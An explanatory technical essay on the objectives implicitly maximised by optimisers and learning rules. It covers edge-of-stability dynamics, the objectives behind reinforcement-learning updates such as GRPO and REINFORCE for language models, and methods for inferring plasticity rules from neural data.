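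Idealised AdamW and Muon can reach different solutions even with the same stated loss and decay strength λ, because AdamW limits the size of each entry in a weight matrix and Muon limits the matrix's largest singular value. Suppose λ = 1 and the best weight matrix is two by two with every entry equal to 1, so its singular values are 2 and 0. AdamW can reach this matrix exactly, because no entry exceeds 1. Muon has to keep the largest singular value at 1 or below, so it stops with every entry at ½.

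These optimisers also use different measures of step size. Sign descent takes the steepest direction when step size is measured by the largest change to any single weight, and Muon does when it is measured by the spectral norm of the change. Neither measure is a metric of the form aᵀMa.

### Training at the edge of stability

The sharpness S is the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights, measured by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. On the loss ½Sx², a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when the sharpness is above 200.

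In 2021 Cohen and others found that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks usually doesn't stay below this limit, even when training succeeds. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose for about 2,900 steps until it reached the limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate, the loss went up, and the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, which calmed the oscillations. This cycle repeated for the rest of training, while the loss fell over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness rises.

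The drop has an explanation that Damian and others published in 2023. Let the weights oscillate around a central point, a distance x along the direction u of greatest curvature. The gradient they encounter is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

where ∇L and ∇S are the slopes of the loss and of the sharpness at the central point. The second term drives the oscillation and changes sign with x, so it averages out. The third contains x², which is never negative, so its effects accumulate. Oscillating weights therefore descend the sharpness as well as the loss.

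For the loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)² and a learning rate of 0.5, the limit on sharpness is 4, and the sharpness at (2, ½) is 4.25. Gradient descent that starts nearby can't settle there, even without label noise. The error r alternates in sign and grows, and each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r², as before. The weights move along the curve until the sharpness is below 4.

Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillations to obtain a smooth path, the central flow. When one direction is oscillating, it is

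w′ = −∇L − ½σ²∇S

where σ² is the variance of the oscillation. They determine σ² by requiring the penalty to cancel the tendency of the sharpness to rise, so that S stays at 2/η. This is the same as removing from the gradient step the part that would increase the sharpness. The implied objective is then the stated loss with a constraint, that the sharpness may not exceed 2/η. Doubling the learning rate halves the sharpness allowed. Along the central flow the loss never rises, so it is a Lyapunov function for the averaged weights even though it isn't one for the actual weights.

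The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow side by side on several kinds of small network, including transformers. The image models trained on 1,000 pictures, and the sequence models learned to sort eight numbers. The central flow stayed close to the weights from gradient descent and predicted both the smoothed loss and the size of the oscillations. It was less accurate at large learning rates and with cross-entropy loss, which is used to train language models.

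They also tested gradient flow on Barrett and Dherin's modified loss. Below the stability limit, it approximated gradient descent slightly better than plain gradient flow, which was already a good approximation. Both failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arose. In these full-batch experiments, the sharpness constraint therefore mattered much more than the modified loss's gradient penalty.

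This result makes it harder to interpret experiments that explicitly add a derived penalty. According to Cohen and colleagues, Geiping and others (2022) found that penalising the squared gradient could help full-batch training match the test performance of minibatch training. This benefit may support the modified loss, but it could also have come from a tighter limit on sharpness, because an explicit penalty makes training unstable at a lower sharpness. In one run at a learning rate of 0.01, Cohen and colleagues added the penalty that the modified loss implies for a rate of 0.04, and the sharpness levelled off at about 78 instead of 200.

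The same doubt applies to the test by Smith and colleagues. For full batches, Cohen and colleagues' formula implies that a penalty strength of 1/64 at a learning rate of 1/512 would lower the limit from 1,024 to about 304. A fairer test would follow the penalised flow with steps small enough to avoid oscillation. Cohen and colleagues expect it to show no improvement in test performance.

Optimisers that adapt their step size have an edge of stability too. The simplest case is normalised gradient descent, in which every step has length η. At the edge, the oscillations keep the average multiplier on the gradient at about 2/S, the largest stable value. The central flow then descends approximately

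L + η²S/8

so here the sharpness enters as a fixed penalty instead of a limit. Removing this penalty from the flow of a closely related optimiser made it slower in the long run, because it passed through sharper regions where it had to take smaller steps.

The central flow also predicts the path well for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. But Cohen and colleagues note that even when RMSProp is simplified to use one step size for all weights, its central flow isn't a gradient flow and doesn't suggest any function that always decreases. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) builds on their code to model Adam itself.

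### Tests on language models

Language models train on minibatches, usually with AdamW, so the full-batch results may not carry over. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it at various learning rates. A run is at the edge of stability if the lowest learning rate that makes the simulation diverge is close to the one the run is using.

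Cai and colleagues first had to deal with a different instability. At the checkpoints they examined, the loss curved slightly downwards in some directions. A quadratic that curves downwards has no minimum, so the simulation diverged at every learning rate, although real training remained stable. The downward curvature was usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest upward curvature, and they added just enough upward curvature to cancel it.

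With that correction, many of the checkpoints were at the edge. In one set of runs, training was at the edge for much of the time with batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences, but the simulations with batches of 256 stayed stable after the early phase. Lowering the learning rate also moved training away from the edge. The sharpness could rise to the new limit after a small cut, but after a large one it stayed below the limit for the rest of the run. Since most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, the limit may no longer constrain the weights when training finishes, although it has already done so for much of the run.

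These experiments locate the stability limit but don't test whether a central flow predicts a language model's path. Cohen and colleagues describe a central flow for minibatch training as an open problem.

Chen and colleagues looked for the edge of stability in language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters, using a version of Muon without momentum. For gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic, the loss stops falling from one step to the next at exactly the learning rate where each step reverses the one before and the weights are on the border of instability. With Muon, the expected change in the loss hovered around zero, as it does at the edge of stability, but successive steps were far from exact reversals, though they became more opposed as the batches grew. An averaging argument for Muon therefore can't assume that the weights simply bounce back and forth.

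## What do the reinforcement learning updates used on language models maximise?

Developers train language models to reason largely through reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the parameters θ change by

Δθ = (η/M) Σ Zᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)

Here M is the number of answers, π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to answer yᵢ, and Zᵢ is the answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one less likely. Each answer receives a single undiscounted mark at its end, so the problem caused by omitting the discount factor in other policy gradient methods does not arise here.

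Algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate the advantages. Designers usually justify their choice as a way to reduce noise, but *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that it also changes what training maximises. Let p be the chance that the model answers a question correctly. For several popular algorithms, training performs gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over all questions, where h is an increasing function that depends on how the algorithm calculates the advantages.

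### From advantages to an objective

The proof assumes that an answer's advantage depends only on whether it is right and on how many of the other M − 1 answers are right. Call that number s, and let bₛ be the advantage of a right answer and aₛ that of a wrong one. For a fixed s, the average of Z∇log π(y) over the model's possible answers is the sum of Z∇π(y). Right answers contribute bₛ∇p to this sum. Wrong answers contribute −aₛ∇p, because their total probability is 1 − p. Averaging over s then gives

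expected update = h′(p) ∇p

where h′(p) is the average of bₛ − aₛ when each of the other answers is right with probability p. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of h(p). Such an h always exists because p is a single number, just as an objective always existed for an animal choosing between two options. These updates therefore have an objective in the strictest sense.

REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, gives right answers an advantage of 1 and wrong answers 0. The difference between them is always 1, so h(p) = p. A common variant, RLOO, subtracts the average mark of the other answers. This reduces noise but leaves h unchanged, because it shifts both advantages equally. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that including the answer's own mark in the average multiplies the expected update by (M − 1)/M. This is the same as lowering the learning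 rate.

Rejection sampling averages the gradients of the right answers and skips the question if there are none. A right answer's advantage is then M/(s + 1), and

h′(p) = (1 − (1 − p)ᴹ)/p

As M grows, this approaches 1/p, the slope of log p. An algorithm that keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of right answers follows the gradient of log p exactly.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its R1 model, subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a very large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so h′(p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the slope of 2 arcsin √p. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) independently derived the same objective in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* and pointed out that the arcsine transformation stabilises the variance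 of an estimated success rate.

The factor h′(p) by which each algorithm multiplies the gradient of p is:

| Algorithm | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, unlimited answers | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 answers | 7.7 | 1.99 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, unlimited answers | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO, 8 answers | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The idealised formulas greatly overstate the emphasis on hard questions when groups are small. At p = 0.01, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a right answer. GRPO's factor can never exceed √(M − 1), which is 2.65 for groups of eight, and a factor of 10 would require at least 101 answers per question. With groups of two, the factor is 1 for every p, so GRPO has the same objective as REINFORCE.

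Group size is therefore part of the objective for GRPO and rejection sampling. Gong and colleagues adjust it during training to minimise the error in the estimated gradient for a fixed total number of answers, and report better results than with fixed sizes. They analyse RLOO, where group size affects only the noise in that estimate, but under GRPO the same adjustment would also change h during training.

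The factors in the table multiply ∇p, which is usually small when p is close to 0 or 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as giving very hard and very easy questions larger advantages than balanced ones. This is true relative to REINFORCE but not in absolute terms. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong answer is −0.38, so the average magnitude is 0.66. If four of the eight are right, every advantage has a magnitude of 1.

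### When the choice of h matters

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to p itself. With only one question, every increasing h ranks models in the same order. With many questions, a model flexible enough to answer them all correctly maximises every h by doing so. They compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard classification losses, which give comparable classifiers when there is enough data. They accept that h may affect the path of training, and that its practical effects are hard to guess with several questions.

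The choice does matter if the questions compete for limited capacity. Suppose a model devotes a share c of its capacity to question A and the rest to question B, and answers them correctly with probabilities 0.9c and 0.3(1 − c). The best split depends on h:

| h | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| log p | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

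Since log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, a model that maximises it can't let p fall to zero on any question, even when that would raise its average score.

The choice of h also matters if training stops early. Suppose each question has its own parameter and p is the sigmoid of that parameter. At the same learning rate, p takes 108 units of time to rise from 1% to 50% when h is p, 20 when it is the arcsine function and 6 when it is log p. The rise from 50% to 99% takes 108, 20 and 103 units. Maximising log p is therefore the fastest of the three on hard questions but slow to bring easier ones close to 100%, so the best choice depends on the mix of questions and on when training ends.

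*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a crossover of this kind. Its method, MaxRL, uses rejection sampling's objective with a baseline to reduce noise. In one experiment, a 360-million-parameter model trained for 50 epochs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best accuracy after about 10 epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook them at about 30 epochs and finished higher. MaxRL also matched or beat GRPO on four maths benchmarks with models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

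The paper also tested the objective on image classification, where one can calculate the gradient of log p exactly. REINFORCE made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely tracked training on the exact objective.

Part of the explanation is that rejection sampling rewards a model for getting an answer right occasionally. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With M answers per question, rejection sampling climbs

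pass@1 + ½ pass@2 + … + (1/M) pass@M

while REINFORCE climbs only the first term. Extra samples reduce the noise in REINFORCE, but in rejection sampling they also add terms to the objective. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to graded marks by replacing pass@k with the best mark among k answers.

Putting more emphasis on hard questions can also reduce single-answer accuracy. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters directly on pass@8, which weights each question by 8(1 − p)⁷, where p is the model's chance of answering it correctly in one attempt. This weight is about 7.5 at p = 0.01 but less than one millionth at p = 0.9. Over five runs of 500 steps, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while average single-answer accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

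For any one question, the gradients of p and pass@8 point the same way. But all the questions share the same parameters, so a step that helps with hard questions can hurt performance on easy ones, which have almost no weight in pass@8. The two overall gradients were nearly at right angles at the start of training, with a cosine of 0.03, and the cosine had fallen to −0.25 by the end. Maximising log p should cause less of this conflict because it multiplies each question's gradient by a factor that never falls below 1, which may be why MaxRL didn't show the same trade-off.

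Even so, log p isn't always the best choice. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) analyses a family of objectives whose factor is p^−γ, so γ = 0 gives p and γ = 1 gives log p. The best γ depends on how developers will measure performance, how easily training changes each question's p, and how noisy the updates are. Large values of γ give more weight to groups with very few right answers, whose gradients are also the noisiest.

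Zheng also warns that comparing objectives at the same learning rate can make a larger step look like a better objective. In its idealised form, GRPO multiplies the gradient of p by at least 2 on every question, so some of its lead over REINFORCE in the timing example comes from larger steps. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps, and cite a 2025 comparison by Khatri and others in which RLOO was competitive with GRPO.

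Developers can also change h without touching the advantages. According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, the Kimi 1.5 model trained on each question with a frequency proportional to 1 − p, so harder questions came up more often. Combined with GRPO's advantages, this has the same effect as replacing the arcsine objective with

arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p))

The second term is largest at p = ½, so the objective puts less emphasis on perfecting answers that are already mostly right.

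### Dividing by length

The derivation of h requires all right answers in a group to share one advantage and all wrong answers to share another. GRPO's original formula breaks this condition because it also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show how GRPO's division by response length affects training. Short right answers get a stronger push per token than long ones, which favours brevity. But long wrong answers get a weaker penalty per token, so training favours them over short wrong ones. For example, an advantage of −1 comes to −0.01 per token over 100 tokens, but only −0.001 over 1,000. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source versions of PPO that they checked, although the formula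 for PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, doesn't contain it.

Dividing by length also means the expected update is generally not a gradient. Suppose a question has one right answer, one short wrong answer and one long wrong answer. Making the right answer more likely raises the group's average mark, which makes the advantages of both wrong answers more negative. Because these advantages are divided by length, the short answer's penalty grows more than the long one's. But moving probability from the short wrong answer to the long one leaves the average mark unchanged, so it doesn't affect the push towards the right answer. The two cross-derivatives are therefore unequal, and the update fails the symmetry test.

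The update can even make the right answer less likely. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% and is 10,000 tokens long, one wrong answer has a probability of 79% and is the same length, and another wrong answer has a probability of 20% and is 100 tokens long. In a model with a separate parameter for each answer, the update pushes hardest against the short wrong answer. The long wrong answer gains more probability than the short one loses, so the right answer becomes slightly less likely. Without the division by length, it would become more likely.

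Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition maths problems. Under both versions, answers grew longer as the model improved. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter without reducing accuracy. People had often taken the longer answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, as a sign of developing reasoning skills, but these results suggest that some of the growth came from GRPO's formula.

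Dr. GRPO removes the division by standard deviation as well as by length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers supporting evidence from a simpler training method, which produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones, and found the same performance trends with and without the length correction. Dividing by length seems to affect how long answers are more than how often they are right.

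### Clipping

Generating answers uses a lot of compute, so developers sometimes take several update steps on the same batch. After the first step, the answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model. GRPO and PPO compensate by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They also clip this ratio, which stops the update from pushing a token any further once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction.

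If the clipping limit is 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 1% in a right answer gets no further push once it passes 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it cannot reach. Within a single batch, clipping therefore restrains rare tokens in right answers but leaves common ones free to rise.

On the first step, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the results about h(p) hold. On later steps, the update depends on the old parameters as well as the current ones, so a single vector field over the current parameters can't describe it. Thrampoulidis and colleagues say their formula for GRPO is only a proxy on these steps. The experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* don't show what clipping adds, because every method trained on answers from the current model.

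### The penalty for leaving the starting model

GRPO's original formula also subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, meant to keep the model close to a reference model, usually the one training started from. The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers, where π and π_ref are an answer's probabilities under the model and the reference model.

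*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the penalty's updates descend a different divergence from the intended one. When the answers come from the current model, the penalty's average value is the intended divergence. But the update treats the sampled answers as fixed when it computes the gradient, much as TD learning treats its target as fixed, so it ignores how the parameters affect which answers the model gives. The result is the gradient of the reverse divergence, the average of log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's answers. The intended penalty mainly discourages answers that the reference model rarely gives, whereas the reverse one mainly discourages the model from dropping answers that the reference model does give.

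The difference can be large. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, the reference model gives the right answer 1% of the time, and the advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation. Suppose also that β is 0.04, the default in a widely used software library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote. Training with the intended penalty would reduce the wrong answer's probability to about one in a billion, while the gradient that GRPO actually uses would leave it at 4%.

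Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. The standard deviation shrinks as the model becomes more certain, so the penalty gets weaker relative to the reward. The wrong answer's probability would end at about 0.16% with very large groups, but would stay at 4% with groups of two, where GRPO has the same reward objective as REINFORCE.

These figures describe where training would end up, not how long it would take. For very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun's formula gives a final chance of the right answer of at least 1/(1 + β²), however rarely the reference model gives that answer, as long as it sometimes does. But a model that gets a question right once in a million attempts will almost never produce a right answer to learn from.

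Vojnovic and Yun derive these results without clipping and don't test them in a training run. Some reasoning work omits the penalty. Liu and colleagues, for example, set β to zero. They argue that when a program checks the answers, the model doesn't need to stay near its starting point, because the checker remains accurate however far the model moves. Developers who do use the penalty can restore the intended gradient by multiplying each term by the ratio of new to old probability. Training the same model with and without that factor would test the prediction directly.

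## Can the objective be inferred by watching a network learn?

Anyone can look up the update formula for the algorithms used on language models and work out what it maximises. The brain's learning rule is unknown, so experimenters have to infer it from some mixture of neural activity, synaptic changes and behaviour before they can ask about its objective. Very different rules can produce the same observations, and even a known rule can fit several objectives.

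### Hebbian changes without Hebb's rule

Neuroscientists often treat Hebbian changes at synapses as indirect evidence against error-driven learning in the brain. *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, 2026) shows that this inference is unreliable if the weights also decay.

Take a layer with inputs x, weights W and outputs y = Wx. At each step the weights change by g − γW, where g is the learning signal from any rule at all and γ is the strength of the decay. Once the weights have stopped changing on average, the two parts cancel:

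average g = γW

The Hebbian change is yxᵀ, the product of every output with every input. To compare it with g, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. This inner product is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction, and here it is

⟨average g, average yxᵀ⟩ = γ⟨W, average yxᵀ⟩ = γ × average |y|²

which is positive whenever the layer is active. The argument never uses the formula for g. Decay shrinks the weights and Hebb's rule enlarges them, so any signal that holds its own against decay has to resemble Hebb's rule to some degree.

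With weight decay, the neuron that receives an input of 2 and should produce 6 settled at a weight of 2.4 and an output of 4.8. Because the output is still too low, the error pushes the weight up by 0.24 at every step, and decay pulls it back by the same amount. Hebb's rule would also push the weight up, since the input and output are both positive. An experimenter who measured only the upward push would therefore mistake the neuron's gradient descent for Hebbian learning. Without decay, the weight settles at 3, where the error is zero and there is no upward push.

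Koplow and colleagues suggest that the learning signal in a real synapse would be fast, while decay would be a slow biochemical process, such as the shrinking of the small spine on which the synapse sits. A short plasticity experiment might therefore measure only the signal and miss the decay.

Koplow and colleagues trained small networks and measured the cosine between the learning signal and the Hebbian update, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In one example from an image classifier at the end of training, it was 0.930 with strong decay and 0.051 with none. They also trained a network to imitate another network's outputs under four different learning signals, with these average cosines:

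| Learning signal | No decay | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Adam | −0.02 | 0.66 | Weights fell to zero |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Random network | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Direct feedback alignment is a version of feedback alignment that sends the output error straight to each layer. In the last row, the signal came from a second network with random weights and no access to the correct answers, so the rule couldn't learn the task. The signal was only partly random, because Koplow and colleagues chose its sign to push the overall size of the weights towards a target. Without some outward push, decay would have shrunk the weights to nothing. The effect can also be slight. In a transformer with the strongest decay, the cosine reached only 0.09 for the random signal, compared with 0.88 for gradient descent.

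Noise has the opposite effect. In the one-weight example, the error-driven change is proportional to 12 − 4w and the Hebbian change to 4w. If noise makes w fluctuate around 2.4 with variance σ², the average of their product is

23.04 − 16σ²

which is negative once the standard deviation exceeds 1.2. When the weight happens to be high, the Hebbian change is large and the error-driven change is small or negative. An experimenter who compared them step by step would then call the synapse anti-Hebbian, while one who averaged each change first would still call it Hebbian, since the averages are 2.4 and 9.6 whatever the noise.

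For regression, Koplow and colleagues predict that the border between the two regimes lies where γ is proportional to σ², and simulations of a two-layer network matched this prediction. They struggled to reproduce the anti-Hebbian effect in classification tasks and outside the last few layers of much larger networks. Some layers of their larger networks also looked anti-Hebbian despite strong decay, which they can't yet explain. So the theory gives good reason to doubt what a Hebbian signature means, but it doesn't reliably predict when one will appear.

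### Rules that come to follow a gradient

Conversely, a rule that nobody designed as gradient descent may come to act like it. *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio, 2025) studies neurons that receive an ordinary input and, at a different time and through separate synapses, an instructive signal that carries information about errors. The change in either set of synapses is the neuron's response to one signal times the incoming activity of the other, minus decay. Plasticity that depends on a second pathway in this way is called heterosynaptic.

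Let p be the neurons' response to the ordinary input, a the incoming instructive activity and V the instructive weights. For a single input, V stops changing when

V = (η/γ) p aᵀ

The instructive signal then produces a response Va, which is proportional to p. Substituting for V shows that this response also equals

φ VVᵀ∇L, where φ = γ/(η p·∇L)

and ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to p. If φ is negative, the ordinary weights descend the loss, with VVᵀ acting as a matrix of learning rates. If φ is positive, they climb it. A large network therefore learns only if φ has the right sign throughout. Ziyin and colleagues prove that its sign is the same in every layer of a standard network with ReLU neurons, because p·∇L is the same in every layer.

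This is gradient descent in a weak sense. The network's own activity determines the matrix VVᵀ, so the result guarantees only that the update doesn't point uphill, which is about what a freely chosen metric would guarantee. The same update is also Hebbian, because the response is proportional to p, so whether an observer calls it gradient descent or Hebbian learning is partly a matter of description.

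The simulations are more informative, because they compare the updates with the ordinary gradient. Ziyin and colleagues trained 100 networks with four hidden layers and randomly chosen connections, and the updates became aligned with the negative gradient as training went on. In another experiment, four-neuron circuits evolved for 200 generations, selected for their performance on a regression task after 100 training steps. Neurons that fired once followed Hebb's rule, and neurons that fired twice followed the two-signal rule. The share following the two-signal rule rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and the updates became more aligned with the gradient. The error signal didn't have to evolve, though, because every circuit included a neuron that carried the difference between the output and the correct answer.

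If so many circuits can approximate gradient descent, their wiring reveals little about which algorithm they use. Ziyin and colleagues conclude the same about brain anatomy, except that the two-signal connections have to exist. They leave open whether the instructive weights need to settle, and why φ developed a consistent sign in networks where the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### Reading a plasticity rule off neural activity

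Neural activity is much easier to record than synaptic change. In 2020 Isomura and Friston proposed a way to get from one to the other, on the assumption that both descend the same cost function. The method starts from an equation for how a neuron's activity x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, responds to inputs o:

x′ = −ln(x/(1 − x)) + w·o + h

where h sets how easily the neuron fires. Integrating the right-hand side over x and reversing the sign gives a cost whose downhill slope is this equation:

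L = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − x(w·o + h)

The plasticity rule then comes from differentiating the same cost by the weights. If h is fixed, the downhill slope in each weight is x times its input, which is Hebb's rule. In the full model, h depends on the weights, which adds a term that keeps them bounded. For the excitatory part of a weight, W₁, the rule is

W₁′ = average(xo) − average(x) · σ(W₁)

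where σ is the sigmoid function. Learning stops when σ(W₁) equals the share of the neuron's activity that occurs while the input is on. If the neuron's average activity is 0.5 and the average of xo is 0.4, σ(W₁) settles at 0.8.

Integrating over activity can't recover any part of the cost that depends only on the weights, but that part would change the plasticity rule. Isomura and Friston chose a form for it and treated the rest as negligible. With this choice, the cost matches the variational free energy, an upper limit on how improbable the inputs are under a model of their causes. The neuron's activity then represents the probability that a hidden cause is present, and its baseline excitability represents the prior probability of that cause, before any input arrives.

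*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on rat cortical neurons grown in dishes with 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and 32 of the electrodes delivered pulses based on them. Sixteen of these each copied source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 otherwise, and the other sixteen did the reverse. Each of the 100 training sessions delivered one pattern per second for 256 seconds, followed by about four minutes of rest. Over the sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in plasticity reduced this change.

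Isomura and colleagues estimated the prior and the initial connection strengths from the first ten sessions, then used the model to predict the other 90 sessions without further recordings. In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and they report predicting more than 80% of the responses in session 100. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes the experiment as the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform this kind of inference.

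The 4% figure is less impressive than it looks. Isomura and colleagues calculated the "observed" synaptic strengths, rather than measuring them, by putting the recorded responses into the model's own formula for where learning stops. They calculated the predicted strengths by putting predicted responses into the same formula. The predicted responses are a better test, but the neurons were averaged in groups according to which source they preferred over all 100 sessions, so the grouping already contained some information about the sessions to be predicted.

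A more basic objection is that calling a system "Bayesian" predicts almost nothing by itself. By the complete class theorem, any system that minimises a cost under uncertainty can count as doing Bayesian inference under some prior. Isomura and colleagues accept that free energy can arguably describe any data, but reply that a prior recovered from early recordings makes predictions that could fail. They tested some of these predictions by changing the cultures' excitability. Simulated networks learned poorly when their prior probability for each source was 0.2 or 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5. Cultures also learned poorly when given diazepam, which lowers excitability, or bicuculline, which raises it.

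The reply works for the particular cost function, but it doesn't justify the label. Someone who proposed the same activity equation and plasticity rule without mentioning priors would have made the same predictions. Many other models would also predict that neurons learn poorly when they are far too excitable or not excitable enough. A stronger test would fit several rival rules to the same ten sessions and compare their predictions for the remaining sessions.

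### Classifying rules and inferring rewards

Researchers can also train a classifier to recognise learning rules. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, ran 1,056 training experiments on image and sound tasks with four rules: gradient descent with momentum, Adam, feedback alignment and information alignment, which learns its feedback connections. They recorded simple statistics during training, such as the average and spread of each layer's weights or activities. Their best classifier rarely confused the rules, compared with the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. It also did well on network designs it hadn't encountered, but did worse when the new networks learned without labels or were much shallower.

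When recordings were noisy and came from a small sample of neurons, activity identified the learning rule more reliably than weights did. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that recordings from several hundred neurons might be enough. Measurements spread widely over training were much more useful than the same number taken close together, and a classifier fitted to data from only one third of training did worse on the other two thirds. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) adds that the relevant statistics depend on both the network's architecture and its learning rule, neither of which an experimenter knows in advance.

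Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, point out that such a classifier needs training examples labelled with the true rule, which we don't have for the brain. It can also choose only among the rules it was trained on. The classifier of Nayebi and colleagues identifies how a network learns, whatever its loss, so it doesn't reveal the objective. For inferring the objective, Portes and colleagues cite simulations by Kepple and others (2021) in which networks with different objectives took characteristically different amounts of time to learn tasks.

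Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain an animal's behaviour, without considering the learning rule. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to mice. Mice hunting crickets appeared to switch between a few objectives during each hunt, and mice learning a labyrinth appeared to value different things as they learned. In both cases the inferred rewards predicted actions that the model hadn't been fitted to. But these objectives describe the behaviour at a given time, and they can change during learning even if the learning rule, and whatever it improves, stays the same. The method also can't distinguish between goals that have produced the same behaviour so far, such as the two possible goals of the coin-collecting agent before the experimenters moved the coin.

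### Experiments that separate rival rules

Disturbing the weights also exposes differences between learning rules. The neuron with a weight of 2.4 looked Hebbian only because it was near its resting point. If it starts at a weight of 5, its output is 10, well above the target of 6, so the error weakens the synapse while Hebb's rule would strengthen it. Koplow and colleagues derive a range around the resting point within which the Hebbian resemblance is guaranteed. In this example, the range is 2 to 3. Recordings from early in learning are therefore more useful for telling the rules apart than recordings from a well-trained animal.

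Changing the inputs can distinguish the rules even when the network starts at the resting point. If the input doubles to 4 and the target stays at 6, the output jumps to 9.6. The error-driven change becomes negative, while the Hebbian change becomes four times as large. Isomura and colleagues similarly changed the inputs to their cultures, using sources that were either unmixed or mixed equally. The estimated connection strengths still changed in a direction that lowered the new free energy, but each condition had only four experiments, and the strengths were again calculated from the model's formula.

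The most precise disturbance is to change how neural activity affects behaviour. In a brain-machine interface, an animal's neural activity moves a cursor through a decoder chosen by the experimenter. Portes and colleagues use this setup to distinguish two kinds of learning. A supervised rule needs an internal model of how each neuron affects the cursor, and that model is out of date as soon as the decoder changes. A reinforcement rule introduces small random variations and keeps those that help, so on average it follows the true gradient without such a model.

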